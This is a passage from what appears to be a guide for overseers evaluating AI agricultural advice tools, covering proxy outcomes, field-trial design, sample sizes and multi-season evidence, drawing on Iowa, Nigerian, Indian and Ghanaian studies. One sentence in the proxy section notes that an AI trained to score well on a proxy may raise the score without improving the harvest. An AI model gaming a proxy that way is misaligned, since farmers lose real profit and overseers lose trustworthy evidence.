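PPI++ improves precision less than the surrogate index does. When the proxy was valid and a fifth of the outcomes were available, PPI++ helped about as much as doubling the number of real outcomes, while the index helped as much as multiplying it by eight. On the retailer's data, PPI++ helped only about as much as having 6% more outcomes. However, its average error there was 1.6%, and its intervals contained the full-data effect 97.2% of the time. For a decision that affects many farms, that reliability matters more than the index's speed.

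PPI++ can also fail when the outcome is rare. In a subset of 30,000 users from the advertising experiment, only about two or three in a thousand bought anything, and the method's 95% intervals contained the effect measured in the full data only 85% of the time. An overseer studying total crop failure should therefore count the failures in each group as well as the farms.

Waiting for a random 200 harvests is safer than using the first 200, because early harvests tend to come from farms that sowed early, have warmer land or grow fast-maturing varieties. Chen simulated a similar case in which people joined an experiment over time and only the first fifth had outcomes. When the treatment's effect grew over time in a way that the early measurements didn't capture, PPI++ underestimated the average effect by 34%, and its intervals contained the true effect only 57% of the time. With outcomes from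 a random fifth of the same people, the error was 2% and the intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time.

The error was smaller when only the mix of people changed. The early outcomes alone then underestimated the effect by 47%, but PPI++ was off by only 5% because the measurements captured most of the difference. The error may be larger on farms. If a late drought ruins the fields that followed advice to sow late, none of the early harvests will show it. The overseer should draw the sample before the season starts, wait for results from every farm in it, and count a failed crop as a yield of zero.

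### Admitting, calibrating and retiring a proxy

Before using a proxy, the overseer should write down which outcome it replaces, for what kind of update, and on which farms. Soil nitrate might stand in for profit when a developer changes a nitrogen formula for Iowa maize, but that doesn't justify using it for sowing dates or for wheat. The overseer should then go through VanderWeele's questions and check old trials with several nitrogen rates to see whether the proxy can detect both too little and too much nitrogen. Canopy color would look much the same at 177.5 and 237.5 kg/ha, so it should be paired with a measurement that can reveal excess, such as soil nitrate.

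Overseers should use a new proxy only to choose which updates go to a field trial first. They can start replacing trials with it once they have enough past updates of the same kind to estimate, after correcting for noise, how often it would lead them to approve a useless one. Few farm tools will reach that point soon. Even for those that do, overseers should put a random share of the approved updates through a trial, because otherwise nobody would see how they turned out.

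The overseer should recalibrate the proxy every season with a random sample of harvests, because old calibrations can quickly become inaccurate. In one of Chen's simulations, the outcome became 40% more sensitive to the proxy after the index was fitted, and the index's 95% intervals then contained the true effect only 31% of the time. For a tool that gives probabilities, the overseer can group fields by their predicted chance of a response and compare that chance with the share of each group that responded in trials.

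Tests often miss serious errors, so the fact that none has raised an alarm is a poor reason to keep a proxy. It would be safer to let its approval lapse after a fixed period, perhaps three seasons, unless new harvests support renewing it. The overseer should withdraw approval at once if a trial gives good evidence that an update improved the proxy but reduced profit. The overseer should also suspend approval until someone has rechecked the proxy if there is a new sensor, a new kind of update, or a decision to train the AI to score well on the proxy. With such training, the AI may learn to raise the score without improving the harvest.

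## Designing a field trial that tests the advice

An overseer who learns after harvest that a field trial made the wrong comparison has to wait a year to try again.

### Testing the action and testing the offer

An overseer can test either the recommended action or the offer of advice. To test the action, researchers apply the recommended treatment to some plots and a different treatment to others, and make sure each plot gets its assigned treatment. To test the offer, they give the advice to some farmers and not to others, then measure the results on all the farms, including those where farmers received the advice but didn't follow it.

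*Site-specific fertilizer recommendation using data driven machine learning enhanced wheat productivity* reports trials at 277 sites in Ethiopia, which compared fertilizer rates from a machine-learning model with two blanket rates, one national and one local. The model's rates raised wheat yields by an average of 16% over the national rate and 25% over the local one, and raised profit by $412 and $580 per hectare. They did worse than the national rate at 14% of sites and worse than the local rate at 21%, though some of those losses may be due to chance, since a comparison at a single site is noisy. The trials are good evidence that the model's rates beat the blanket ones on average when someone applies them, but they don't show how many farmers would apply them.

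In *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance*, Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of offering field-specific fertilizer advice, in a trial with 792 households in 99 villages in northern Nigeria. Extension agents used Nutrient Expert, a phone and tablet tool that calculates fertilizer rates for a single field. In 33 villages, they gave farmers the tool's advice for their main maize plot and the expected return. In another 33, they also explained how much that return could vary with the price of maize. Farmers in the last 33 villages, the control group, got the standard regional advice.

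| Gain in yield over the control group | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool's advice | 0.11 t/ha (not statistically significant) | 0.19 t/ha |
| Tool's advice and price information | 0.25 t/ha | 0.37 t/ha |

Farmers had been harvesting about 2 tonnes per hectare, and the tool predicted more than 5 if they followed its advice. It recommended about 150 kg/ha more nutrients than they had been using. In the second year, farmers who also got the price information applied only 15 kg/ha more than the control group, and their net revenue was about $69 per hectare (14%) higher.

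Researchers who managed the plots themselves had found much larger gains from Nutrient Expert's rates. Oyinbo and colleagues cite 1.6 t/ha in the Philippines and 0.9 t/ha in China. Soils and farming differ between these countries, so farmers' reluctance to follow the advice explains only part of the gap.

An overseer usually needs both tests. If a trial tests only the offer and yields don't improve, the advice may have been wrong, or it may have been right but too expensive to follow. In Nigeria, only households in the wealthier half of the sample applied significantly more fertilizer. It makes sense to test the action first, because nobody should urge thousands of farmers to use a fertilizer rate that hasn't worked on plots.

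Studies that test the effect of offering advice to farmers are much rarer than on-farm trials of the advice itself. In *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice*, Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues (2023) cite a review of 61 on-farm trial studies of fertilizer advice tailored to individual fields, 58 of them from Asia. They found only three studies of what happened when farmers in sub-Saharan Africa received such advice.

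### Choosing the comparison

A trial's result depends as much on what the advice is compared with as on the advice itself.

| Comparison | What it shows if the tool does better |
| --- | --- |
| What farmers do now | Farmers would gain by switching to the tool |
| A simple fixed rule, such as one good regional rate | The tool's extra complexity is worth something |
| Another tool | This tool is the better choice of the two |

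A tool can easily beat current practice if current practice is poor. Suppose the optimal nitrogen rate in a region averages 177.5 kg/ha, with a standard deviation of 70 kg/ha between fields, and farmers have been told to use 100 kg/ha everywhere. If every field responds like the invented one, that blanket rate loses an average of $218 per hectare relative to the optimal rates. A tool that explains 20% of the variation between fields loses $78, so a trial would show a gain of $140. But a single rate of 177.5 kg/ha would lose $98, so $120 of the gain comes from a better average and only $20 from tailoring the rate to each field.

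The same question arises in Ethiopia, where the comparison was with blanket rates. A third treatment that applied the model's average rate at every site would separate the effect of changing the average rate from the effect of varying the rate by site.

In *Fertilizer recommendations for maize production in Ghana*, Asamoah, Heuvelink and colleagues compared a machine-learning model with three other methods of setting fertilizer rates. The model's rates gave the highest average yield at seven of 14 sites. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first at three or four sites by chance, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The best-performing method also depended on the region, and in the semi-deciduous forest zone the model didn't come first at any site.

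In the Nigerian trial, the control group received the standard advice to apply 120 kg/ha of nitrogen and 60 each of phosphate and potash, or 240 kg in total. The tool's recommendations averaged between 235 and 251 kg, so it barely changed the total amount advised. However, only the tool's users also learned when and where to apply fertilizer. The share of farmers who placed fertilizer beside each plant rose by 14 to 23 percentage points, and the share who split their nitrogen into several doses rose by 12 to 19. Much of the gain in yield may therefore have come from general advice that a leaflet could give. Oyinbo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate group with only this general advice would have allowed stronger conclusions.

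A 2025 comparison in the Indian state of Odisha shows how the control group can change what a trial measures. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomized rollout of the AI forecasts that India's agriculture ministry texted to 38 million farmers. Farmers in 57 administrative blocks got the forecast by both recorded voice call and text message, while the control group, farmers in 61 other blocks, got it only by text. Surveyors then phoned 1,007 farmers from the first group and 1,051 from the second.

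PxD says the survey is meant to estimate how the forecasts affect farmers' behavior and crops. But because the control group had the forecast too, the comparison can measure only what the voice calls added. If the two groups behaved alike, the forecast might have been useless, or farmers might already have learned everything they needed from the text messages. Measuring the effect of the forecast itself would require a group that didn't receive it.

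### Strips, farms or villages

After choosing the comparison, the overseer should assign the treatments at random. Randomization deals with confounding because it makes the two groups similar on average in soil, skill, wealth and other factors, including unmeasured ones.

Nitrogen rates are most naturally tested in strips. In a strip trial, a farmer applies each treatment in long strips across a working field, so all the treatments share the same weather, seed and farmer. The strips in Practical Farmers of Iowa's *Can We Reduce N Rates to Corn and Improve ROI?* (2026) averaged about 9 meters wide and 400 meters long.

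The order of the strips has to be random too. Suppose the soil gets deeper from left to right, so that each strip would yield 50 kg/ha more than the one to its left. If the tool's strip is always to the right of its partner, every pair overstates the tool's benefit by 50 kg/ha, and adding more pairs doesn't remove the error.

When advice affects the whole farm, the overseer has to randomize farms rather than strips within a field. A farmer who knows the monsoon forecast can't set it aside for half a field, and may respond to it by planting more land or taking other work. If neighbors are likely to share the advice, randomizing whole villages is safer. Maertens and colleagues give this reason for randomizing villages in Nigeria.

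Larger units make a trial less precise because farms in the same village tend to resemble one another. The number of farms has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of farms studied in each village, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in yield that lies between villages. With eight farms per village and an ICC of 0.05, as Oyinbo and colleagues assumed, the trial needs 1.35 times as many farms. With 50 farms per village it would need 3.45 times as many, so it is usually better to study a few farms in each of many villages.

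### Blocking for soil differences

Randomization alone can, by chance, put most of one treatment's strips on the best soil. Blocking reduces this risk. The overseer divides the field into blocks of neighboring strips and puts every treatment in each block in random order. Practical Farmers of Iowa repeated each treatment at least four times, typically with the farmer's usual nitrogen rate and a reduced rate side by side in each repetition.

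The analysis then compares strips within the same block, so differences between blocks cancel. If three-quarters of the variance in yield lies between blocks, only the remaining quarter obscures the result, and the trial needs about a quarter as many strips as it would without blocks. On a slope, running the strips up and down the hill also helps, because each strip crosses both good and poor soil.

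Researchers stratify villages by grouping similar ones and randomizing within each group. In Odisha, they randomized within each grid box of the forecast. Farmers in the same box had the same forecast, so any difference between them couldn't be due to one group expecting earlier rain.

### Farmers who ignore or share the advice

Some farmers will ignore the advice. Dropping them and comparing only those who followed it with the control group brings back the confounding that randomization removed, because farmers choose whether to follow advice.

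Suppose an overseer offers advice to a random half of the farms in a trial, and half of the farmers offered the advice follow it. Following it raises yield by 300 kg/ha, but the farmers who follow it were already better farmers than those who don't.

| Farmers | Yield without the offer | Yield with the offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The half who would follow the advice | 9,500 kg/ha | 9,800 kg/ha |
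| The half who would ignore it | 8,500 kg/ha | 8,500 kg/ha |
| Average | 9,000 kg/ha | 9,150 kg/ha |

Comparing adopters with non-adopters gives a gain of 1,300 kg/ha, more than four times the true effect. Comparing adopters with the whole control group still gives 800 kg/ha. The right comparison, between everyone who got the offer and everyone who didn't, gives 150 kg/ha. This is the intention-to-treat effect, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to pay for the service.

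The overseer can also estimate the effect on farmers who followed the advice by dividing 150 kg/ha by one half, the share who followed it, which gives 300 kg/ha. This works only if the offer had no effect on farmers who ignored the advice and nobody in the control group followed it.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also make useful advice look bad. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) offered a monsoon forecast to farmers in Telangana, India, and more than 85% took it. Farmers who expected late rains were more likely to want the forecast, and in the control group such farmers invested less in their crops. A simple comparison of farmers who took the forecast with those who declined it could therefore have suggested that forecasts discourage investment.

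Sharing advice usually makes it look less effective than it is. If 30% of the control farmers in the example hear the advice from neighbors and follow it, the control group's average yield rises by 90 kg/ha, and the measured effect of the offer falls from 150 to 60 kg/ha. Farmers do share weather information. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) cites a trial in Pakistan in which farmers who got no forecast were more likely to adjust their behavior when more of their peers had received one.

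To keep the forecast from spreading to the control group, Burlig and colleagues randomized by village and left some distance between villages. They also surveyed two or three farmers in each forecast village who hadn't been offered the forecast, and found no sign that it had changed their beliefs about the monsoon. This check is worth copying because it costs little and can show whether sharing has contaminated the control group. It can also reveal a benefit to neighbors, which an overseer should count in the tool's favor.

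### How many strips a trial needs

A useful rule for the size of a trial is

n = 16 × (SD / difference)²

where n is the number of strips in each arm (each treatment group), SD is the standard deviation of yield among strips treated alike, and the difference is the smallest effect the trial should be able to detect. The 16 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. The exact figure is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7.

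Suppose strip yields on the invented field have a standard deviation of 800 kg/ha, and a trial compares a tool's nitrogen rate with the optimal rate. If the tool's rate is 60 kg/ha too low, yield falls by 787.5 kg/ha, and the trial needs 16 × (800 / 787.5)², or about 17 strips per arm, to detect the loss. If the rate is 60 kg/ha too high, yield falls by only 112.5 kg/ha, and the trial needs about 809 strips per arm.

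Measuring profit removes this imbalance. The cost of nitrogen is known, so only the value of the grain varies by chance, with an SD of $0.16 × 800, or $128 per hectare. Both errors cost the farmer $72 per hectare, so detecting either one takes 16 × (128 / 72)², or about 51 strips per arm.

| Error in the tool's rate | Strips per arm, measuring yield | Strips per arm, measuring profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
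| 60 kg/ha too little | 17 | 51 |
| 60 kg/ha too much | 809 | 51 |
| 30 kg/ha too little | 129 | 809 |
| 30 kg/ha too much | 3,236, and yield is higher | 809 |

Excess nitrogen is easier to detect by its effect on profit than on yield, because the trial only has to show that the extra 60 kg didn't produce the 337.5 kg of grain needed to pay for it, not that it reduced yield. An overseer who sizes a trial to detect a yield loss could use 17 strips per arm and still have almost no chance of noticing that the tool wastes fertilizer.

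Halving the error from 60 to 30 kg/ha cuts the lost profit to a quarter, from $72 to $18 per hectare, so a trial that measures profit needs 16 times as many strips to detect the loss, or more than 1,600 in total. With good blocking it might need about 400, which is still too many for one farm but possible across a hundred farms.

Most strip trials are much smaller. In 2025, Practical Farmers of Iowa ran 27 trials in which farmers in four states reduced their usual nitrogen rate by 11 to 112 kg/ha. Yields fell significantly in 16. At all three sets of prices considered, the cut saved money in 11 trials and lost money in eight. In the remaining eight, the result depended on the prices.

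With so few strips, a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be large enough to matter. Chris Von Holten, who farms in Illinois, cut his rate by 22 kg/ha and harvested about 690 kg/ha less. The difference wasn't significant, so the researchers' method treated the yields as equal, and the summary of his trial reports a likely saving. At the measured yields and mid-range prices, he would have lost about $79 per hectare. The trial doesn't show whether he saved or lost money, so an overseer should report the range of plausible losses instead of assuming there was no loss.

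The same formula works for farms and villages. Oyinbo and colleagues wanted to detect a yield gain of 508 kg/ha, which is 25% of an average yield of 2,033 kg/ha. Yields in earlier survey data had an SD of 1,676 kg/ha, so the formula gives 174 households per group. Multiplying by 1.35 to account for households being grouped in villages gives 235, close to the 244 they calculated. The gains they found were smaller than 508 kg/ha, but the trial could still detect most of them, partly because yields in their sample had an SD of only about 930 kg/ha. The analysis also adjusted for each farm's yield before the trial, which usually improves precision.

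### Why several rates are better than two

The calculations above compare a tool's rate with the optimal rate, but nobody knows the optimal rate before the trial. A trial of only two rates can show which one did better but not what the best rate is. On the invented field, 147.5 and 207.5 kg/ha earn the same profit. A trial comparing them would find no difference, even with thousands of strips, and would not show that the best rate is halfway between them.

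The Iowa trials have this weakness. When a farmer lost money by cutting nitrogen, Practical Farmers of Iowa could conclude only that the cut was probably too large and a smaller one might pay. Ten of the farmers also applied no nitrogen to some strips. Those strips show how much yield the soil supports without it and add a third point to the curve.

Three points are enough in principle to find the optimal nitrogen rate. Without noise, the invented field would yield 5,000 kg/ha with no nitrogen, 8,750 kg/ha with 100 kg/ha of nitrogen, and 10,000 kg/ha with 200 kg/ha. Only one quadratic curve passes through those points, and the optimal rate on that curve is 177.5 kg/ha.

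More strips and more rates are worthwhile when results are noisy. With the same SD of 800, the farmer could use 20 strips, four each at 0, 75, 150, 225 and 300 kg/ha. A quadratic curve fitted to the results would estimate the optimal rate to within about 16 kg/ha 95% of the time. A two-arm trial would need 102 strips just to show that 237.5 kg/ha is less profitable than 177.5.

The gain is large because every strip helps to estimate the whole curve, and very low and very high rates have large effects on yield. But the gain depends on fitting the right shape of curve. Suppose yield on another field rises in a straight line from 5,000 kg/ha to 10,000 kg/ha at 150 kg/ha of nitrogen, then stays flat. The best rate is 150 kg/ha, but a quadratic curve fitted to the same five rates would put it at 208. Adding strips would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. The overseer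 should therefore fit several shapes of curve and include a few rates close to the likely optimum.

A trial with several rates can also test many recommendations, whereas a two-arm trial tests only one. Once researchers have a response curve, they can calculate the profit from any rate within the range tested. They can therefore use the same 20 strips to judge a dozen tools, or a version of a tool released two years later, as long as the developers didn't train the tools on data from those strips.

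Compared with the optimal rate, the strips without nitrogen would lose the farmer $630 per hectare, and those at 300 kg/ha would lose $300 per hectare. With strips the size of those in Iowa, all 20 would reduce the farmer's profit by about $1,650, which the overseer should expect to pay.

### When opposite effects cancel out

A trial can miss a real effect if good advice leads different farmers to do opposite things. Burlig and colleagues planned for this in Telangana. In May 2022 they offered a forecast of the monsoon's arrival to 497 households in 100 villages, and used 495 households in another 100 villages as the control group. They offered insurance against a late monsoon to households in 50 more villages.

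The forecast was for rains at about the usual time. Farmers who had expected early rains, and so a longer season, planted 22% less land than similar farmers in the control group. Those who had expected late rains planted 21% more and spent 31% more on their crops. The average effect on investment across all farmers was close to zero, so a researcher who saw only that average might have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast.

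Before revealing the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer when they expected the rains to come, which made it possible to separate these effects. They had also registered a plan to group farmers by these expectations in the analysis. They changed from two groups to three because about 40% of farmers already expected rain within the forecast dates, but other groupings gave similar results.

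The effect on profit was much less clear, partly because floods hit many of the villages in July. For farmers who had expected late rains, the estimated effect had a standard error of $344. The trial could reliably detect only an effect about 2.8 times that error, or $964, which would have roughly doubled the control group's average profit of $971.

Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those who had expected late rains produced 57% more than similar control farmers. Their profits rose by an estimated $498, with a standard error of $518. These results are weaker evidence than the results on planting, because the researchers hadn't planned to look at that group separately. Food consumption per person rose by 7% across everyone offered the forecast, which is better evidence that farmers benefited overall.

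According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, the trial's findings have helped inform government decisions to expand the forecasts. The trial tested a statistical forecast issued about 40 days before the rains, so its results apply to other forecasts only if they are similarly accurate and farmers trust them as much.

Fertilizer advice can have the same problem. If a tool tells half of its users to add 30 kg/ha of nitrogen and the other half to cut 30, average use won't change even if everyone follows the advice. The overseer should ask all the farmers in the trial, including the control group, what rate they intend to use, and run the tool for all of them without showing the control group its advice. The overseer can then compare farmers who were told to add nitrogen with control farmers who would have been told the same, and do the same for cuts.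 Farmers who already intend to use the tool's rate add to the trial's cost but provide little information.

### Planning for lost plots and missing farmers

Before planting, the overseer should write down the main outcome, the comparisons, the groups to analyze, and what to do when something goes wrong in the field. Carvajal Janke, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating human-AI workflows for field research in viticulture*, asked an AI research system to choose 50 vines for virus testing in a California vineyard, and made their own plan for 100. They sampled 97 of the vines in their own plan but only 41 of those in the AI system's plan, which had no instructions for replacing missing vines.

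Replacing lost plots can bias the trial if the advice caused the loss, so a field where the crop failed because the farmer sowed too early has to stay in the results. Farmers who stop growing the crop are harder to deal with. In Oyinbo and colleagues' trial in Nigeria, about 13% of households didn't grow maize on the chosen plot in the first year, and 16% didn't in the second. If advice leads the weakest farmers to give up maize, the average yield of those who remain will rise even if nobody's crop has improved. The researchers checked whether dropouts could explain their results and found that the main conclusions held. Measuring whole-farm income as well as maize yield would also help, because that income includes earnings from whatever the farmers grew instead.

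## How many seasons a conclusion needs

A trial with a thousand strips can still lead to the wrong conclusion if all of them grew in the same year. Weather that raises every yield equally cancels out when researchers compare neighboring strips. But weather can also change how much the advice helps, and because it does so on every strip at once, adding more strips doesn't average the effect out.

Suppose a tool recommends cutting nitrogen from 177.5 to 137.5 kg/ha on fields like the invented one. The cut loses $32 per hectare in the expected season but gains $32 per hectare in the warm, wet season, when the soil supplies an extra 40 kg/ha of nitrogen. If the trial runs in a warm, wet year, adding strips will only make researchers more confident that the cut pays.

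One year of data can mislead. In *How Close Are Farmer-Applied Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates To The Economic Optimum?*, Baum and Archontoulis compared farmers' nitrogen rates with the optimal rates in 755 Iowa trials. They found no consistent evidence of overuse from 2023 to 2025. The 2025 results alone would strongly suggest overuse, because 83% of fields got more than enough nitrogen that year. But 41% of fields got too little in 2023, and 47% did in 2024. Farmers applied less on average in 2025 than in either earlier year, but the optimal rate fell further.

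### Season, site and strip

The variance of a trial's result (the square of its standard error) has three parts. If researchers use new sites each year, it is

variance = V(season) / Y + V(site) / (Y × S) + V(strip) / (Y × S × P)

where Y is the number of seasons, S the number of sites per season, and P the number of pairs of strips at each site. V(season) measures how much the benefit of the advice varies from year to year across all farms, V(site) how much it varies between farms in the same year, and V(strip) the noise in comparing one pair of strips. More strips reduce only the last part, and more sites reduce the last two. Only more seasons reduce all three.

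Suppose a tool's benefit has a standard deviation (SD) of $20 per hectare between seasons and $40 between sites. The profit from a single strip has an SD of $128, as in the earlier examples, so the difference between two strips has an SD of $181.

| Trial | Season part | Site part | Strip part | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 season, 10 sites, 100 pairs each | 400 | 160 | 33 | $24/ha |
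| 1 season, 1,000 sites, 1 pair each | 400 | 2 | 33 | $21/ha |
| 1 season, 10,000 sites, 1 pair each | 400 | 0.2 | 3 | $20/ha |
| 4 seasons, 250 sites a year, 1 pair each | 100 | 2 | 33 | $12/ha |

Going from 1,000 sites to 10,000 in one season lowers the standard error by less than $1. Spreading the original 1,000 pairs over four seasons nearly halves the standard error at little extra cost, but it takes three more years.

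### Three years of Iowa trials

The Iowa Nitrogen Initiative has run more trials than almost any overseer could afford. Iowa Corn's *Iowa Nitrogen Initiative Year in Review for 2025* (2026) gives average optimal rates of 196 lb/acre in 2023, 226 in 2024 and 171 in 2025. If these years are random draws from Iowa's possible seasons, the long-run average can be estimated as follows, in lb/acre:

mean = (196 + 226 + 171) / 3 = 197.7

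SD between years = 27.5

standard error = 27.5 / √3 = 15.9

95% interval = 197.7 ± 4.303 × 15.9 = 197.7 ± 68

The average optimal rate could therefore be from about 129 to 266 lb/acre (145 to 298 kg/ha). The multiplier is 4.303, rather than the 1.96 used when the SD is known, because three years give only a rough estimate of how much seasons vary.

Running more trials each year would hardly change this interval. Iowa State University Extension's *Residual soil nitrogen from crop year 2025* lists 180 trials for 2023, 330 for 2024 and 420 for 2025, enough to pin down each year's average to within a few pounds. An analyst who treated the 930 trials as independent would report a margin of about ±3 lb/acre, more than 20 times too narrow. (Iowa State University Extension puts the 2024 average at 224, which would make the correct margin ±66.)

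More years would help a great deal. This table assumes that the SD between years stays at 27.5 lb/acre, or 31 kg/ha.

| Seasons of trials | 95% margin for the average optimal rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | ±277 kg/ha |
| 3 | ±77 kg/ha |
| 4 | ±49 kg/ha |
| 5 | ±38 kg/ha |
| 10 | ±22 kg/ha |

*Wisconsin Nitrogen Trials Help Improve Crop Decisions* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Wisconsin's state program of farm nitrogen trials runs each project for at least two years to capture differences in weather. Two years can show that results vary but are far too few to estimate how much.

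The Iowa calculation assumes that yearly averages follow a roughly normal distribution, that the trials represent the same kinds of farms each year, and that the years are independent with no long-term trend. None of these assumptions is quite true. The Initiative has been recruiting more fields that receive manure, which could shift the average. Nitrogen also carries over between years. After the 2025 harvest, the top foot of soil in 34 trial fields held an average of 25 kg/ha, three times as much as a year earlier, which could lower the optimal rate in 2026. If neighboring years resemble each other, three years of data provide less information than three independent years would.

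The weather in 2026 may have outweighed that leftover nitrogen. *Historic Iowa rainfall washed nitrogen away from crop roots* (Smith, 2026) quotes an agronomist at a farm cooperative who believes lost nitrogen was a major reason for the year's lower yields. If so, the trials may show a much higher optimal rate than in 2025.

### Returns on planting in India and Ghana

Season effects can be much larger where farmers depend on unreliable rain. In *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, Rosenzweig and Udry studied the return on money farmers spend around planting, for example on plowing and fertilizer. Their data covered farmers in four Indian villages from 2005 to 2011 and 1,352 households in 75 Ghanaian communities from 2009 to 2011.

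Better farmers may spend more, so Rosenzweig and Udry needed differences in spending that were unrelated to skill. In Ghana, an experiment had given randomly chosen households cash or rainfall insurance, which led them to invest more. In India, the researchers used official monsoon forecasts, which affected spending differently on different soils. They estimated how returns depended on rainfall, then combined the estimates with 26 years of rainfall records from India and 65 from Ghana. This showed how much a study's result would depend on the year it took place.

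In both countries, a single-year estimate had only about a 5% chance of falling within 30 percentage points of the expected return, and a 6% chance of falling within 50 points. Rosenzweig and Udry consider these figures too generous, because they are based only on rainfall and assume that each year's return was measured perfectly. In one group of Ghanaian villages, the estimated return was 54% in the first year, −192% in the second and 248% in the third. After correction for sampling noise, the estimates were still 51%, −166% and 229%.

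The 5% figure needs some care, because an error of 30 points would hardly matter in India, where the estimated average return was above 600%. It would matter more in Ghana, where the average was about 100%. The figure also depends on how strongly returns respond to rain, which can be estimated only roughly from the data. A more direct check uses the variation in Ghana's returns across areas and years, which had a standard deviation of about 150 points after correcting for sampling noise. If returns follow a normal distribution, a single result would fall within 30 points of the average about 16% of the time. The true chance may be lower, since the three years of data may have missed the worst and best weather, but even at 16% a single result is a poor basis for advising farmers.

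### Using different places instead of different years

Comparing wet places with dry places in one year would be much faster than waiting for wet and dry years. Rosenzweig and Udry tried this in Ghana, where rainfall varied widely between communities. They estimated the effect of total rainfall on returns separately for each of the three years. Only one of the three estimates fell within the margin of error of the estimate they got by following the same households over time.

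Confounding is a likely reason. Households in rainier places tended to be wealthier, and wealth can affect both how much risk farmers take and what they earn from it. Similarly, according to the Iowa Soybean Association, optimal nitrogen rates fall from east to west across Iowa, but the east gets more rain and the west has deeper soils. Comparing the two regions in one year can't separate the effect of rain from that of soil.

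Rosenzweig and Udry also used each year's comparison between places to predict later returns in 11 areas. The correlations with actual returns were −0.20, 0.38 and 0.44. But two years of data on the same households predicted the third year's returns no better, with a correlation of 0.39. None of these correlations was statistically significant, so confounding is the stronger argument against comparing places instead of years.

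Contrasting sites are still worth having, because regions don't fully share a season. The Manure Scoop found that the optimal rate in one region of eastern Iowa rose by 30 kg/ha from 2023 to 2024, with no statistically significant change in any other region. If the season effects in R regions have a correlation of ρ with one another, one year of trials across them is worth

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / R)

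seasons in a single region. With four regions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.6 seasons. Even with an unlimited number of regions it would be only two.

### Long-term experiments

Some research stations already have decades of results. Rothamsted in England has grown wheat with different fertilizers on its Broadbalk field since 1843, and the University of Illinois's Morrow Plots turned 150 in 2026, according to AgriNews' *Morrow Plots continue to do their job* (2026). An experiment at one site near Ames, Iowa, described in *Modeling Long-Term Corn Yield Response to Nitrogen Rate and Crop Rotation*, provides 16 years of optimal nitrogen rates. For maize after soybeans, they ranged from 42 to 241 kg/ha, with an average of 149 and an SD of 48. The margin of error for that average is ±26 kg/ha with 16 seasons, but would have been ±119 with three seasons and the same SD.

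One field near Ames can help show how much seasons vary, though it can't provide the average for all of Iowa. If long records had established that Iowa's average optimal rate has an SD of 31 kg/ha between years, the multiplier for the three recent years would fall from 4.303 to 1.96, and the margin from ±77 to ±35 kg/ha. The larger SD from Ames would give ±54 kg/ha, still narrower than ±77. An overseer can therefore learn more from a few new seasons by using an old experiment to estimate how much seasons vary.

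Long records can also show which weather matters. Addy, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the effects of inter-annual weather variation (1968–2016) on the functional response*, fitted yield response curves to Broadbalk wheat for 47 harvests. Curves that varied from year to year fitted the data much better than a single curve. A model with wheat variety and six monthly weather measurements explained about 90% of the variation in yield, after a transformation to even out the noise. Much of that 90% probably comes from nitrogen, since average yields ranged from 1.3 tonnes per hectare without it to 7.0 at the highest rate. In the final model, only April temperature changed how strongly wheat responded to nitrogen. The other weather measurements raised or lowered the whole curve.

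Rothamsted has one soil and one climate. Its staff also grew six wheat varieties over those harvests, so some differences between years may be due to variety. Nineteenth-century seasons are a poor guide to how much nitrogen a modern variety needs. *Establishing long-term nitrogen response of global cereals to assess sustainable fertilizer rates* reports that yields on Broadbalk's unfertilized plots have shown no overall trend in 150 years, while yields on its well-fertilized plots in rotation have risen fivefold.

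### Modeling the weather and pooling past trials

Rosenzweig and Udry recommend estimating how the effect of an action changes with the weather, then weighting the results by how often each kind of weather occurs. The World Bank's *External Validity Musings* describes this as a way to work out the effect in good, bad and average years.

Suppose trials of the 40 kg/ha nitrogen cut have covered one warm, wet season, when it gained $32, and one ordinary season, when it lost $32. A simple average is zero. But if weather records show that warm, wet seasons come one year in four, the expected result is

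0.25 × $32 − 0.75 × $32 = −$16 per hectare

and the overseer should reject the cut. Two seasons of trials are enough here only because the example assumes that every warm, wet season has the same effect.

Real seasons are harder to classify. In the Ames experiment, spring rainfall explained only 27% to 45% of the variation in the optimal rate between years. Even a crop simulator adjusted to the site had typical errors of 56 to 68 kg/ha when it estimated each year's optimal rate, compared with about 42 to 48 kg/ha from using the 16-year average every year. The simulator did better on long-run averages, with an error of 12 kg/ha for maize after soybeans, although it was 37 kg/ha too high for maize after maize. Such a model would be safer for estimating an average over many seasons than for correcting the result of one unusual year.

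Pooling past trials is cheaper still. The MRTN method does this, and seven states were using it by 2014, according to Iowa State University (2014). The analyst has to count seasons as well as trials, and check for trends over time. Iowa State University (2025) reports that optimal nitrogen rates have risen over the last 30 years, so recommendations based on older trials may be too low.

Dropping old trials removes some of that bias but also leaves fewer seasons to average. Suppose the optimal rate rises by 1 kg/ha a year and varies around that trend with a standard deviation of 31 kg/ha. An average of the last 30 years would be 15.5 kg/ha too low for next year, with a typical error of about 17 kg/ha. An average of the last 10 years would be 5.5 kg/ha too low, with a typical error of about 11 kg/ha.

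### Waiting a season or releasing the tool

An overseer can't always wait ten years. If the Iowa Nitrogen Initiative is right that N-FACT's rates could save Iowa farmers $432 million a year, each season without those rates is very expensive. But that estimate comes from trials since 2022, so it depends on only a few years' weather.

Suppose 8,000 farmers with 100 hectares each could use a new tool for the next five seasons. From earlier trials, the overseer thinks the tool has a 60% chance of raising average profit by $20 per hectare and a 40% chance of lowering it by $20. Across all the farms, that is a gain or loss of $16 million a season. A large trial next season would identify the better choice about 84% of the time, because weather, with an SD of $20 per hectare, could reverse the result. The overseer will then release the tool to everyone or withdraw it, depending on the result.

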